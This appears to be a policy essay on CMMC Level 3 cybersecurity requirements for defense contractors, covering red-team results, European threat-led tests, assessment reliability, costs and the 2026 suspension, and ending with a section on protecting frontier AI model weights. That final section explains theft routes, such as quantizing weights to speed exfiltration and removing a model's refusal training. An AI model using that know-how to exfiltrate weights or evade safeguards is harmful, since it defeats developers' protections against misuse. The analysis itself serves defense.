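Suppose the prime contractor with the missile drawings hires a firm for two weeks every spring to attack the drawing enclave from the office side of its firewall. The firm finds three weaknesses in the firewall's settings, and the contractor fixes them. That would satisfy all three objectives. But the intruder the threat hunters found had logged in from the purchasing department with an administrator's stolen password. A test limited to the firewall would not have imitated that attack, and defenders who knew about the test in advance would have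 learned little about whether they could spot a real attack.

An assessor could learn more by reading the reports closely. If the same weakness appeared in two consecutive years, the contractor probably wasn't acting on the results. 3.12.1e does not cover this, but the assessor could make a finding under the basic requirements, which oblige contractors to plan and make corrections. The assessor could also ask whether the security operations center had noticed the testers, since a contractor that knew would at least have tried to find out.

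### The yearly review of effectiveness

Requirement 3.11.5e, the yearly review of security solutions against the current threat, sounds even closer to an outcome test. The review must include the actual settings of the contractor's systems, because the department does not want a "solely conceptual" comparison of what products can do.

In the department's example, a security team reads about new incidents in its intelligence feeds, works out which weaknesses the attackers used and looks for similar ones in its own network. It then passes its analysis to the engineers, who might patch systems or add sensors. In this way, if a feed reported that spies were hiding in a certain model of VPN server, the prime contractor could discover that it used the same model and collected no logs from it.

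But the contractor reviews itself, and the department's guidance for this requirement doesn't include the warnings about objectivity that it gives for penetration testing. The people who chose a product may also decide whether it works. DIBCAC sees the intelligence they used, the risks they identified and their results.

No objective sets a level of effectiveness that the contractor must reach. A contractor could meet 3.11.5e after honestly concluding that one of its defenses was weak, or after wrongly concluding that all of them worked. Punishing the honest contractor would be a mistake, since contractors would then stop reporting weaknesses. But without a required level of effectiveness, a "met" finding shows only that a review took place.

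Contractors may also defer this review after a conditional pass, as they may the penetration test.

### What red teams found

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks and essential services in the United States, runs red-team exercises and publishes some of the results. These give some idea of what a formal security program can miss.

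CISA (2023) described a red team exercise at a large critical infrastructure organization with "a mature cyber posture". The team gained lasting access, moved between sites and got close to the organization's most sensitive business systems. The defenders did not notice, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

The next case is closer to Level 3, because federal agencies must apply controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue from which NIST derived the enhanced requirements. CISA (2024) reported on a red-team exercise at a civilian federal agency. The team took over one enclave completely but lacked the passwords to move from there into the agency's Windows network. It got into that network separately through phishing, found an administrator's unprotected credentials and then took over all of it. From there it reached an outside organization whose systems the agency's systems trusted.

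The agency's defenders did not detect the team during the first phase. According to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024), the whole exercise lasted eight months and imitated a long-term, state-sponsored attack. CISA found that the agency collected and kept its logs poorly, and that its defenders relied too much on recognizing known malicious methods. The token threat-hunting program that might pass a Level 3 assessment would have the same weakness. However, the boundary around the enclave did hold the team back for a time, which is some evidence that isolation helps.

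In an exercise that CISA published in November 2024, the attacking team got in through a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets someone run commands remotely. According to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the web shell was left over from another company's earlier security assessment. That assessment had made the organization easier to attack, and contractors that hire penetration testers every year could face the same risk.

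The team went on to take over a domain controller and a dashboard for industrial equipment. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* also criticized the organization's managers. Their security staff had identified a weakness, but the managers misjudged how likely an attacker was to use it and how much harm that would do, and gave it a low priority. An organization in that position could have met 3.11.5e, because its staff had carried out the review.

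The most informative result came in August 2026, when CISA published two exercises it had run simultaneously, one at an organization in the government services sector and the other at a water utility. According to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the methods were nearly identical, so the pair is something like a controlled comparison, though a very small one.

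| | Government services organization | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| First intrusion | The security operations center did not detect it | The security operations center caught and isolated it within minutes |
| What the team did next | Gained higher privileges and moved to other systems | Started again from inside, assuming that an intruder had already got in |
| How the defenders responded | Received alerts but largely let the attack continue | Caught and contained some of the later activity |
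| Final result | Full control of the network | Full control of the network |

*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reported that one of the two organizations didn't know about the intrusion until CISA told it afterward. Both had a security operations center, so checking whether one existed would not have distinguished them. The centers differed in quality, and CISA's lessons reflect this. According to Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026), the lessons include that detection tools miss threats unless staff tune them and that divided responsibilities get in the way of a response.

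These cases show that an organization can have a formal program, security tools and staff to watch them, and still fail to see a competent team inside its network. They don't prove that Level 3 would fail. There is no sign that any of these organizations held a Level 3 certificate, and several had asked for the test, perhaps because they suspected problems. CISA also has reason to publish the exercises with the clearest lessons, which tend to be those in which the organization did badly.

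### Threat-led tests in Europe

European financial regulators have gone further and made such exercises compulsory for some firms. In 2018, the European Central Bank and national central banks adopted TIBER-EU, a common procedure for testing banks and other financial institutions on their live systems. A specialist firm first studies which groups might attack the bank and how. A red team then imitates those groups for several months. Only a few people inside the bank know about the test, so its defenders have to respond as they would to a real attack. Afterward, the red team and the defenders review the test together.

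The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, turned this kind of test into a legal duty for financial firms that the authorities select. TIBER-EU now serves as a guide for carrying it out. The differences from the Level 3 penetration test are large:

| | Level 3 penetration test | Threat-led test under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| How often | At least annually, or after significant security changes | Normally at least every three years |
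| Who decides the scope | The contractor | The firm, but the authorities must approve it |
| Who tests | The contractor's own staff or an outside firm | An outside team for at least every third test, and every time at the largest banks |
| Whom the testers imitate | Nobody in particular, though NIST wants the rules to reflect likely attackers | Groups likely to attack that firm |
| Whether the defenders know | The contractor decides | They don't, apart from a small group that manages the test |
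| What the government sees | Samples of plans and reports, if assessors ask | A summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them |

DORA sets no pass mark either. The authority certifies that the firm carried out the test according to the rules, not that it withstood the attack, so that regulators in other EU countries will accept the test. European regulators seem to regard a red-team exercise mainly as a way to find things to fix. This weakens the idea that the Defense Department could replace its certificate with a red-team result.

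The scheme would also be hard to copy directly. Bank supervisors deal with large banks continually and can follow up on a repair plan, while DIBCAC normally returns only when the certificate is due for renewal. A defense contractor's live systems may also include machines making missile parts. There seems to be no public evidence on whether firms that have undergone TIBER-EU tests suffer fewer serious intrusions, partly because the results are confidential.

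### How reliable the assessments are

Even an assessment that checks the right things can reach the wrong answer. The evidence on this comes almost entirely from Level 2.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) looked at how C3PAOs got permission to work. According to ExecutiveGov, the auditors reviewed 11 of the 48 that had authorization in September 2023. Candidates had to meet 12 requirements, and the auditors found that officials had properly ensured 10 of them. The rest of the picture was worse:

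- The Cyber AB had authorized two of the 11 without keeping a signed agreement and code of professional conduct on file.
- It had authorized four without verifying that their quality control leads were certified.
- It had not adequately verified for any of the 11 that a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead were on staff or under contract.

The second and third failures matter more than the missing signatures, because the quality control lead's job is to watch the assessment team and make sure its work is accurate and complete.

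The auditors blamed the department's chief information officer, who had no process for checking the accreditation body's work. When they published the report, the department had completed one of their ten recommendations, agreed to four and not satisfied the auditors on the other five. They found that DIBCAC, which checks the security of the C3PAOs, had generally carried out its responsibilities.

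The audit examined who may assess and didn't test whether their assessments were correct. An uncertified quality control lead might still be competent. The sample is also old. Mondaq's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report* put the number of C3PAOs at 92 by December 2025, so about half were authorized after the auditors drew their sample.

Contractors have also become less confident in their own scores. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported on a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. The average self-assessed score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, out of a possible 110. But the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

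Contractors may have become less confident because they were preparing for outside assessments and learning what the requirements involved. If so, the lower confidence is healthier than the earlier 94%. The suspension of outside assessments doesn't explain the drop, because it came in July 2026 and the survey took place in May. In Redspin's survey, most of the contractors who saw value in certification beyond winning contracts named independent validation as a reason, according to MeriTalk.

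The best evidence would be a comparison of contractors' self-assessed scores with the scores government assessors gave the same companies, but no such comparison seems to be public. The known mismatches come from legal cases such as Logzone's, which can't be used to estimate the average error. The department could probably calculate this average from its own files, since it holds both DIBCAC's results and the contractors' self-assessed scores.

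These problems bear on Level 3 in different ways:

| Concern | Where it applies | Effect on Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak checks on C3PAOs | Level 2 | Indirect, because a Level 3 contractor needs a C3PAO's certificate first, though DIBCAC can recheck the basic requirements |
| Inaccurate self-assessed scores | Mainly Level 2 | DIBCAC's findings decide the certificate, but the yearly affirmations between assessments depend on the company's own judgment |
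| Assessors can't see how good an activity is | All levels | Strongest at Level 3, where more of the requirements depend on skilled people |

Using government assessors therefore avoids some of the problems with Level 2 but does not solve the third problem in the table. Nobody outside the department seems to have audited DIBCAC's accuracy on the enhanced requirements, and DIBCAC has done hardly any assessments against them.

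### The case for a floor

Supporters of assessments can accept nearly all of this and still think DIBCAC's visit is worth having, because it enforces a minimum standard. A contractor that has no security operations center, has never trained its staff and lets any laptop connect is an easy target, and an assessor can find these gaps in days without putting live systems at risk. The only promise in the program rule is a "consistent methodology", and consistency matters when eligibility for a contract depends on a certificate.

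A second team could also repeat an assessment by checking the same objectives and comparing its findings with the first team's. A contractor that thinks a finding is wrong can appeal, but only within DIBCAC.

A red-team result is harder to repeat or dispute, because it depends on the team's skill, its time and some luck. Suppose two contractors have equally good defenses, and a competent team would get through either one half the time. If one team attacks each contractor once, there is a 50% chance that one contractor passes and the other fails. Awarding a missile contract on that basis would be unfair, and the loser would have little basis for an appeal.

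The water utility's defenders shut out the first intrusion within minutes. If CISA had stopped there, the utility would have looked secure, but the team continued from inside and gained full control. The assessment therefore tested both how the defenders responded to an intrusion and what an attacker could do once inside.

This is a strong argument against using a single red-team exercise as a condition for a contract, but a weaker one against requiring an exercise at all. The Defense Department could keep the assessment as the condition and require an independent exercise during the life of the certificate, with a duty to fix what the team finds, much as DORA does. It could also give the results some weight by letting DIBCAC read the full report before renewal. Contractors would object to the cost, some of them with good reason.

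Software might make tests more comparable because it could run the same attacks against every contractor, which a human team can't do exactly. In *AI penetration testing cannot replace independent cybersecurity assurance*, McGraw writes that the suspension has revived the question of whether automated, AI-based penetration tests could be a faster and cheaper alternative to independent assessment, but he rejects the idea. 3.12.1e also requires human experts as well as automated tools, and a contractor could prepare for a standard set of attacks as easily as for a standard set of questions.

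### A study that could settle it

Nobody has measured whether a contractor with good assessment findings would do better against a skilled attacker. Those who trust the certificate assume such a contractor would, while critics suspect the difference would be small.

The Defense Department could test this by having DIBCAC assess a group of volunteer contractors against the 24 requirements, then sending red teams against all of them, including those that failed, without telling the teams the findings. Each team would have the same goal, such as copying a planted file that looks like a missile drawing, and the same amount of time. The department would record whether the team reached the file, how long the defenders took to notice the team and whether they removed it.

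The study would need about 32 companies in each group, or 64 exercises in total, if red teams reached the file at 90% of the companies that failed the assessment and 60% of those that passed. That would give the department an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If each exercise took three months and ten teams were available, the work would take 21 months. Using the time to detection as the main measure might require fewer companies, because it distinguishes a good defense from a slightly better one.

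The study would be more useful if a second red team attacked some of the same companies and a second DIBCAC team reassessed some of them. This would show which method is more consistent. The department could also compare results for each requirement. If companies with strong isolation held out longer but companies rated "met" for threat hunting did not, the department would know which findings to trust and which assessment objectives to rewrite.

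Volunteers would probably be better defended than average. The exercises could also disrupt production or reveal weaknesses useful to a real attacker. The department would have to keep the individual results secret and publish only the totals.

The department could start with a much cheaper test. At the next few companies where a red team is already due to go in, DIBCAC's assessors could visit first and write down how far they expect the team to get. If their predictions were usually right, that would be the first direct evidence that assessors can judge resistance by inspection. If they did no better than someone who had never visited, the department would have good reason to put more of its effort into testing networks by attacking them.

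## Cost, number of contractors and the 2026 suspension

The Defense Department suspended Level 3 in July 2026, before it had done enough assessments to learn whether they predict how well a contractor would resist an attack. It gave two main reasons, the cost to small companies and a shortage of assessors. Nearly all the public evidence for both reasons is about Level 2.

### What the published cost figures count

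Three figures recur in the debate. GAO reported the department's estimates of assessment costs, which vary by type of assessment. According to MeriTalk, Lyndon Lattie told the House subcommittee in November 2026 what his five-person company had been quoted. The third figure comes from the Small Business Administration (SBA), which supported the suspension, stating that compliance costs affect more than 100,000 small businesses. The law firm alert *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reported the SBA's figure for a single company.

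| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $4,042 to $117,768 | The Defense Department | The assessment only |
| Just under $200,000 | Lattie | Preparing for Level 2, paying the assessor and making any fixes needed to pass |
| Approaching $600,000 | The SBA | One small business's compliance costs |

Lattie's quote is almost $40,000 per employee. Even if his assessor charged the department's highest figure, about $82,000 of the quote would be left for preparation and fixes. The SBA's figure is three times Lattie's quote, and it is unclear how much of it is for assessments and how much is for security measures. If all 100,000 businesses paid the SBA's figure, the total would be about $60 billion.

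None of these figures shows what the 24 enhanced requirements cost.

### Why engineering counts as a new cost only at Level 3

When an agency estimates the cost of a new rule, it normally counts only the spending that the rule adds. Contractors with CUI have had to meet the 110 basic requirements since 2016, according to GAO. The department therefore attributed the cost of the firewalls, encryption and staff time needed to meet them to the older contract clause. At Level 2, CMMC added the cost of proving compliance. At Level 3, it also added the cost of implementing the 24 enhanced requirements, which the older clause did not include.

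Suppose the machine shop never installed multifactor authentication and spends $30,000 on it in 2026, just before a C3PAO assessment. Under the department's method, none of that spending counts as a cost of CMMC, because the shop should have installed multifactor authentication ten years earlier. The owner would say the shop spent the money because of CMMC. Both are right, because the department wants to know what its rule changed and the owner wants to know whether defense work is still profitable.

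This difference explains much of the dispute over cost. A 2019 audit by the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently implementing the requirements to protect CUI. Those contractors had to pay to meet the old requirements just as the new inspections arrived. Companies objected to the first version of CMMC because of its complexity, the number of requirements and above all the price of independent assessments. Many of them were small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defense industry. The simpler 2021 version reduced some of these costs, but not the cost of meeting requirements that already applied.

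### A minimum cost for one small firm

The 2024 rule includes tables of the department's official cost estimates for Level 3. A separate calculation based on staffing shows which choices most affect the cost.

Take a firm with sixty employees that makes a part for a critical missile program and already meets the 110 basic requirements. The calculation uses these assumptions:

- A security specialist costs $150,000 a year, including benefits and overhead.
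- The firm needs one full-time specialist for threat hunting, threat intelligence, the supply-chain plan and the yearly reviews.
- A yearly penetration test costs $40,000.
- Preparing for DIBCAC and taking part in its assessment uses two months of one specialist's time. DIBCAC charges no fee.
- The C3PAO assessment that must come first costs the department's highest figure, $117,768.

For round-the-clock monitoring, the firm could hire five people to staff one seat itself, or it could hire an outside company and share each seat with 19 other customers. Its share would be a quarter of an analyst. Assuming the company charges double the cost of that share, the firm would pay $75,000 a year.

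For comparison, the last column shows a prime contractor with 6,000 employees. It staffs two monitoring seats with ten people, employs four threat hunters, spends $150,000 a year on penetration testing and needs four months of staff time for DIBCAC.

| | Small firm, outside monitoring | Small firm, own monitoring | Large prime contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, per year | $75,000 | $750,000 | $1,500,000 |
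| Hunting, intelligence and plans, per year | $150,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Penetration test, per year | $40,000 | $40,000 | $150,000 |
| Total running cost, per year | $265,000 | $940,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Both assessments, once in three years | $143,000 | $143,000 | $168,000 |
| Three-year total | $938,000 | $2,963,000 | $6,918,000 |
| Per employee, per year | $5,200 | $16,500 | $380 |

The totals in the table are a minimum because they leave out all one-time engineering. The small firm would still have to separate its drawing network, put gateways in front of old milling machines, install a certificate on each computer and buy software to track its equipment. The cost depends on the design, and the real total could be several times higher for a firm that has to rebuild its network. The department's tables are a better starting point for a Level 3 budget.

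The result in the last row would probably hold under any reasonable change in the assumptions. Staffing a monitoring seat costs about the same whether it protects 60 people or 6,000, so Level 3 is a much greater burden for a small firm. The large prime contractor may also already employ most of these people, in which case little of the cost in its column would be new.

Free government services would reduce the cost slightly. According to GAO, the National Security Agency offers defense contractors services including threat intelligence, which had more than 1,600 participants in August 2025, and automated penetration testing, which had more than 500. Level 3 also requires human testers, so the automated service could replace only part of the yearly test. If it halved the cost of the test, the small firm would save $60,000 over three years, or about 6% of the lowest total.

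### How many companies Level 3 affects

The 2024 rule also includes the department's forecast of how many contractors would need Level 3. They are a small part of the defense industry, which GAO estimates at about 200,000 companies, because only contracts involving critical CUI would need Level 3.

The prerequisite limits how many organizations could have applied so far. There were 896 final Level 2 certificates in February 2026. Some of the 357 organizations that DIBCAC had assessed by October 2024 could also qualify without a C3PAO. Even if all the certificate holders and all 357 organizations had perfect scores, which is unlikely, only about 1,250 organizations would have been eligible to request a Level 3 assessment.

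The Level 2 numbers also bear on the claim of an assessor shortage, because private assessors (C3PAOs) were ahead of the Department of Defense's forecast, at least early on. The department expected them to complete 135 assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. By February 2026 they had issued 896 certificates, more than the 808 assessments expected in the first two years combined.

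That doesn't show that there were enough assessors. GAO counted 633 certified assessors in December 2025, 290 of whom could lead a team. If an assessment takes three people a month, they could complete about 2,500 a year, which would cover the forecast for the third year but not the fourth. More companies may also have wanted a certificate before Phase 2 began in November 2026 than the forecast assumed. Lopez reported that Davies thought there were too few assessors to meet that deadline, but not how many the department thought it needed.

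### What GAO found in March 2026

Congress asked GAO to review how the department was implementing the revised program. As part of that review, GAO compared the department's planning documents with seven elements it expects in a comprehensive strategy, such as goals, resources and performance measures. Two analysts scored the documents independently, and a third settled any disagreement. The department fully addressed six of the seven elements. This is a good result for its planning, but GAO did not test whether CMMC makes contractors harder to attack.

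The weak element was planning for factors outside the department's control. GAO identified three:

- The private sector might not train enough assessors.
- Companies, especially small ones, might leave defense work because of the cost.
- The underlying NIST standards would keep changing. Once the department updated its rules, the organizations that train assessors could need up to a year to revise their courses and exams.

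Officials said they had not documented these factors because they could not control them and had not known they needed to document them. Four months later, the department suspended the next phase and cited the first two factors as reasons. It had agreed in March to plan for them. A plan might not have prevented the suspension, but it could have given the department options between continuing as planned and stopping.

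The third factor now affects Level 3 as well. GAO discussed it in connection with SP 800-171, but two months after its report, NIST also replaced the edition of SP 800-172 that Level 3 is based on.

Officials had expected to deal with problems by waiving assessments. GAO noted that a January 2025 department memo ruled out waivers for work restricted to cleared defense contractors, which are companies approved to handle classified information. Critical weapons programs probably involve these companies more often than ordinary contracts do, so waivers would have been least available for the contracts most likely to require Level 3.

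GAO also looked at training for the department's purchasing officials. The program office wanted 70% of the intended staff to take each new CMMC course within a year of the program's start, or about 113,000 people for the introductory course. By September 2025, 267 had finished it. The course was voluntary and had been available for only about seven months, but the shortfall matters for Level 3 because program officials decide which contracts involve critical CUI. An official who doesn't understand the levels could leave a missile program at Level 2 or put an unnecessary burden on a supplier of ordinary parts.

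### The suspension from July to November 2026

On 13 July 2026, the department issued two memos. Davies signed the first, "Removing Barriers to Defense Industrial Base Expansion", which halted the move to Phase 2 and put later milestones on hold. It also created the CMMC Reform Task Force and gave it 60 days to review the whole program.

National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input* (2026) summarizes Duffey's second memo, which told contracting staff how to carry out the suspension. Program offices may require only Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessments, not C3PAO assessments or Level 3 assessments by DIBCAC. Contracting officers must remove requirements for C3PAO and DIBCAC assessments from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts before they exercise an option to extend or when they next make an administrative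 change.

A contract that already required Level 3 could therefore keep the requirement for months, until one of those events occurred. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advised contractors to watch for the amendments.

The department asked industry for comments on the same day. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, noted the awkward timing of a warning also issued on 13 July by the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and 15 foreign partner agencies. It said Russian attackers were targeting poorly configured routers in several sectors, including the defense industry. Mandiant keeps finding spies in routers, among other equipment. Good configuration is already a basic requirement, so the warning mainly supports enforcing Level 2. But finding an intruder already in the router is the sort of work Level 3 requires.

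The task force held its first meeting that week. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026), the group included the department's acquisition, intelligence and security, and legal offices, along with the SBA and the White House. Davies would not name the members or say how many there were, but she promised to publish the group's report.

The request for comments covered seven topics. According to National Law Review's summary, they concern CMMC in general, self-assessments and SP 800-171, and no separate topic covers Level 3 or SP 800-172. One question, reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy, was whether companies' self-assessments had improved their security or were "performed only for compliance purposes". This was a good question about Level 2, where self-assessment is possible. The task force could have asked Level 3 contractors which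 of the 24 requirements had helped them find an intruder, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

On 3 September, eight days before its task force was due to finish the 60-day review, the department formalized the pause. According to MeriTalk, a new memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessments but keep the self-assessments and the underlying security obligations. The department may have acted before the review ended only because contracting officers needed clear instructions before November.

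On 9 September, Davies reported on the comments. The department had received over 1,100 responses totaling more than 10,000 pages, and more than half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that some came from groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance, so a single response could represent many companies. *CMMC Pause*, a later blog post by the security vendor Hive Systems, refers to 997 responses, and the reason for the difference isn't clear.

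The majority in favor of pausing the assessments is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who dislike a rule are more likely to write in about it and the pause saves many respondents money. Assessors had the opposite incentive. The count of responses is also little evidence about Level 3, because most companies affected by CMMC would never need it.

In October, the task force set out several short- and medium-term steps to address long-standing problems with the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). On 18 November, Lattie told the House subcommittee that he and the task force had both concluded that clearer marking of CUI had "the greatest potential to narrow the number of companies subject to these costs". Allison Giddens asked that subcontractors be able to question a marking directly with the government and get an answer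 by a fixed deadline.

Better marking would help Level 3 too, since an agency that can't reliably identify CUI will struggle to tell which CUI is critical. But Lattie was discussing Level 2 costs, and his testimony doesn't show what the task force wants to do with Level 3. The pause was still in force as of that hearing, and the department doesn't seem to have announced a date for Level 3 to return.

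In Redspin's summer 2026 survey, 78.2% of respondents were continuing toward certification despite the suspension or already had a Level 2 certificate, according to MeriTalk. Only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing their certification requirements for subcontractors, and 39.5% were still deciding. Redspin sells assessments, and companies interested in certification may have been more likely to answer. Still, the survey suggests that the suspension will save some suppliers less than the department hopes, because their customers may keep asking for certificates.

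### Whether small firms' costs justify suspending Level 3

Byte Back wrote that the suspension pauses a verification mechanism but does not relieve contractors of the underlying obligation. This is accurate for Level 2, because contractors with CUI must still meet the 110 requirements and false claims can still lead to lawsuits.

For most contractors, only CMMC would have made the 24 enhanced requirements compulsory. With Level 3 suspended, a company that holds the drawings for a whole missile must meet the same 110 requirements as a company that holds one drawing of a steel fitting. The first company has no general duty to hunt for threats, monitor its network around the clock or isolate its drawings, unless its contract requires this in some other way.

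The suspension saves each company more at Level 3 than at Level 2, but it also sacrifices more security. A Level 2 contractor saves an assessor's fee and some preparation. The sixty-person firm in the calculation saves at least $265,000 a year in running costs, plus the cost of engineering, but the missile program loses the defenses that money would have bought.

The cost argument does apply to some Level 3 contractors. Critical programs depend on small suppliers as well as large ones, and $938,000 over three years could strain a small firm more than $200,000 would strain Lattie's company. The firm could try to recover the cost through its prices, but that would be difficult if the government bought only a few parts a year.

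The value of this spending depends on how much the requirements reduce the risk of theft. Suppose losing the firm's drawings would cost the department $50 million, counting the redesign and the advantage to a rival. Spending $938,000 would break even if it cut the chance of theft over three years by about two percentage points, for example from 10% to 8%. If the firm ran its own monitoring team, the cut would have to be about six points. Nobody has measured the reduction, and the loss from a stolen design could be far above or below $50 million. The spending is much easier to justify for a large prime contractor that holds many designs and already has a monitoring team.

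The shortage of private assessors is a weaker reason. It affects Level 3 only through the Level 2 certificate, and Level 3 was not due to become a regular condition of award until November 2027, a year after the deadline that worried Davies. The department could have given contractors on a few critical programs priority with the C3PAOs, or let DIBCAC assess all 134 requirements itself. Any part of the department can still ask DIBCAC to assess a contractor against SP 800-171, and DIBCAC schedules those requests first. The Department of Defense said in 2024 that planning for an assessment typically starts three to six months ahead. A program office worried about a supplier can still get the basic requirements checked, but not the enhanced ones.

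Short of a complete stop, the department could have kept Level 3 for prime contractors on named programs and exempted small suppliers while it looked for a cheaper approach. It could also have paid for shared, secure workspaces. GAO described two such pilot projects for small companies, one with 75 participants in July 2025. A provider that met the enhanced requirements once could spread the cost over many firms, much as an outside monitoring company does. The firms would still have to protect the laptops they use to open the workspace.

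A better argument for pausing Level 3 is that NIST had replaced the 2021 catalogue two months before the suspension, so a company could have spent heavily on 24 requirements that the department was about to revise. Davies and Duffey did not give this reason when they announced the suspension. A pause of about a year to choose requirements from Revision 3 would avoid some of that waste, but the department would need to publish a schedule so that contractors on critical programs knew which defenses to keep paying for in the meantime.

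## Protection levels proposed for frontier model weights

The Defense Department can write security requirements into its contracts, but most AI developers choose for themselves how well to protect their model weights. RAND's 2024 scale of five security levels lets them choose based on the kind of attacker they want to stop. Since then, a task force has drafted a standard for the highest level, and the leading developers have published commitments that mostly fall below that level.

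### What a thief would get

A frontier model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A state that stole it could probably have it working within days, though running it for many users would take a lot of expensive chips.

A single missile drawing is worth much less than a model's weights, because the drawing is a small part of a design and the weights are the finished product. But weights lose value faster, since a missile may stay in service for thirty years and a better model may appear within months.

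The thief would also escape most of the developer's safeguards. Developers use separate programs, called classifiers, to block requests such as those for help with biological weapons, and they close the accounts of people who keep trying. These safeguards work only on the developer's own servers. A thief can also undo much of the model's training to refuse such requests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore treats stolen weights and misuse of its products as two ways the same catastrophe could happen.

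A developer can't keep weights in locked storage until someone needs them, as a contractor can with drawings, because a computer must load the weights into its processors' memory to answer any question. A popular service does this on thousands of machines around the clock. Encrypting the stored file doesn't help much if the attacker controls a machine that has already decrypted it. Researchers also want access to the weights. Lisa Thiergart, first author of the SL5 standard, said in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, that AI companies' researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. She expected companies to confine the weights to data centers.

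### Two terabytes through a narrow channel

The size of the file gives the defender an advantage that a contractor with small drawings doesn't have. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, copying the file takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days:

| Cap on outgoing traffic | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
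| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |

The 18.5-day transfer time helps defenders only if somebody notices the traffic. At Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage, an undetected intruder would have time to copy the model six times. The thief could also cut the transfer to 4.6 days by first storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality.

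A cap this low is practical for a small service because text takes up little space. A model produces text in tokens, short pieces of words of about four bytes each. Ignoring overhead, 10 megabits a second carries 312,500 tokens a second, enough to send 50 a second to each of 6,250 people.

A service with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits a second of outbound bandwidth, enough for a thief to copy the weights in under three hours. The developer would do better to divide its machines into 1,000 groups, each with its own copy of the weights and a cap of 1.6 megabits a second. Copying the weights through one group would then take 116 days and crowd out answers to its users. But a thief who controlled all 1,000 groups could take a piece from each and still finish in under three hours.

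None of this stops an employee from carrying out a drive, so a cap has to come with physical security and checks on staff.

### RAND's attackers and levels

Nevo and colleagues published the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after an interim report in 2023. Five of the six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, runs a security company now called Irregular. According to Irregular's short summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, the team identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each was for different attackers.

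*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", meaning the people, time and money behind one operation. The attempts in the third column are illustrative.

| Attacker | Rough size of the operation | What it might try | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | Passwords leaked from other websites | SL1 |
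| Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | The same false email to hundreds of companies | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Paying an engineer to copy the weights | SL3 |
| Leading state agencies, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | A secret software flaw combined with a recruited employee | SL4 |
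| The most capable state agencies, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Tampering with servers before delivery | SL5 |

The same agency can appear in either of the last two rows, depending on how high a priority it gives to stealing the weights. The budget in the last row is a hundred times larger, so a developer that could resist a state's routine spying might have little chance of stopping an operation the state had made a priority.

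Nevo and colleagues made weaker claims about the higher levels. A system at SL3 can likely stop a crime syndicate, but one at SL5 "could plausibly" stop a top-priority state operation, so a developer that implemented every recommended measure might still lose its weights.

### The measures for SL3, SL4 and SL5

Each level builds on the one below. Irregular calls the benchmarks preliminary, and the boundaries between neighboring levels are only approximate.

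At SL3, a developer keeps every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems and reduces the number of people who can access them. It hardens the model's interfaces so that programs can query the model but can't read the weights file. It also watches for dishonest insiders and brings in outside red teams.

SL4 has to withstand an agency that can combine hacking, recruited staff and pressure on suppliers. The developer has to protect the weights while they are in use, for example with confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. SL4 also calls for tighter limits on outgoing data and closer control of hardware.

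SL5 would put training and research on completely isolated networks, and physically limit traffic between the outside world and machines that hold weights. It would also need new hardware that stores the weights and releases only the model's answers, like the devices banks use to apply a secret key without revealing it.

Suppose an attacker steals an administrator's password, as the group at the prime contractor did. At SL3, few administrators' passwords give access to the weights, and monitoring might catch the misuse. At SL4, the administrator's account can't read the weights from memory. At SL5, the attacker has no network connection to the machines and would have to get someone or something into the building.

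Nevo and colleagues thought that developers could carry out the most urgent measures, including centralizing copies of the weights and starting to use confidential computing, within about a year if they prioritized them. They did not think a company could reach SL5, the level meant to defend against the most capable states, in 2024. Reaching it might take about five years and would probably require the government's help.

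### What others have published since

The most direct follow-up is the SL5 standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force behind it has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators, chip suppliers and national security officials. Some participants would have to pay for these measures, and others might sell them.

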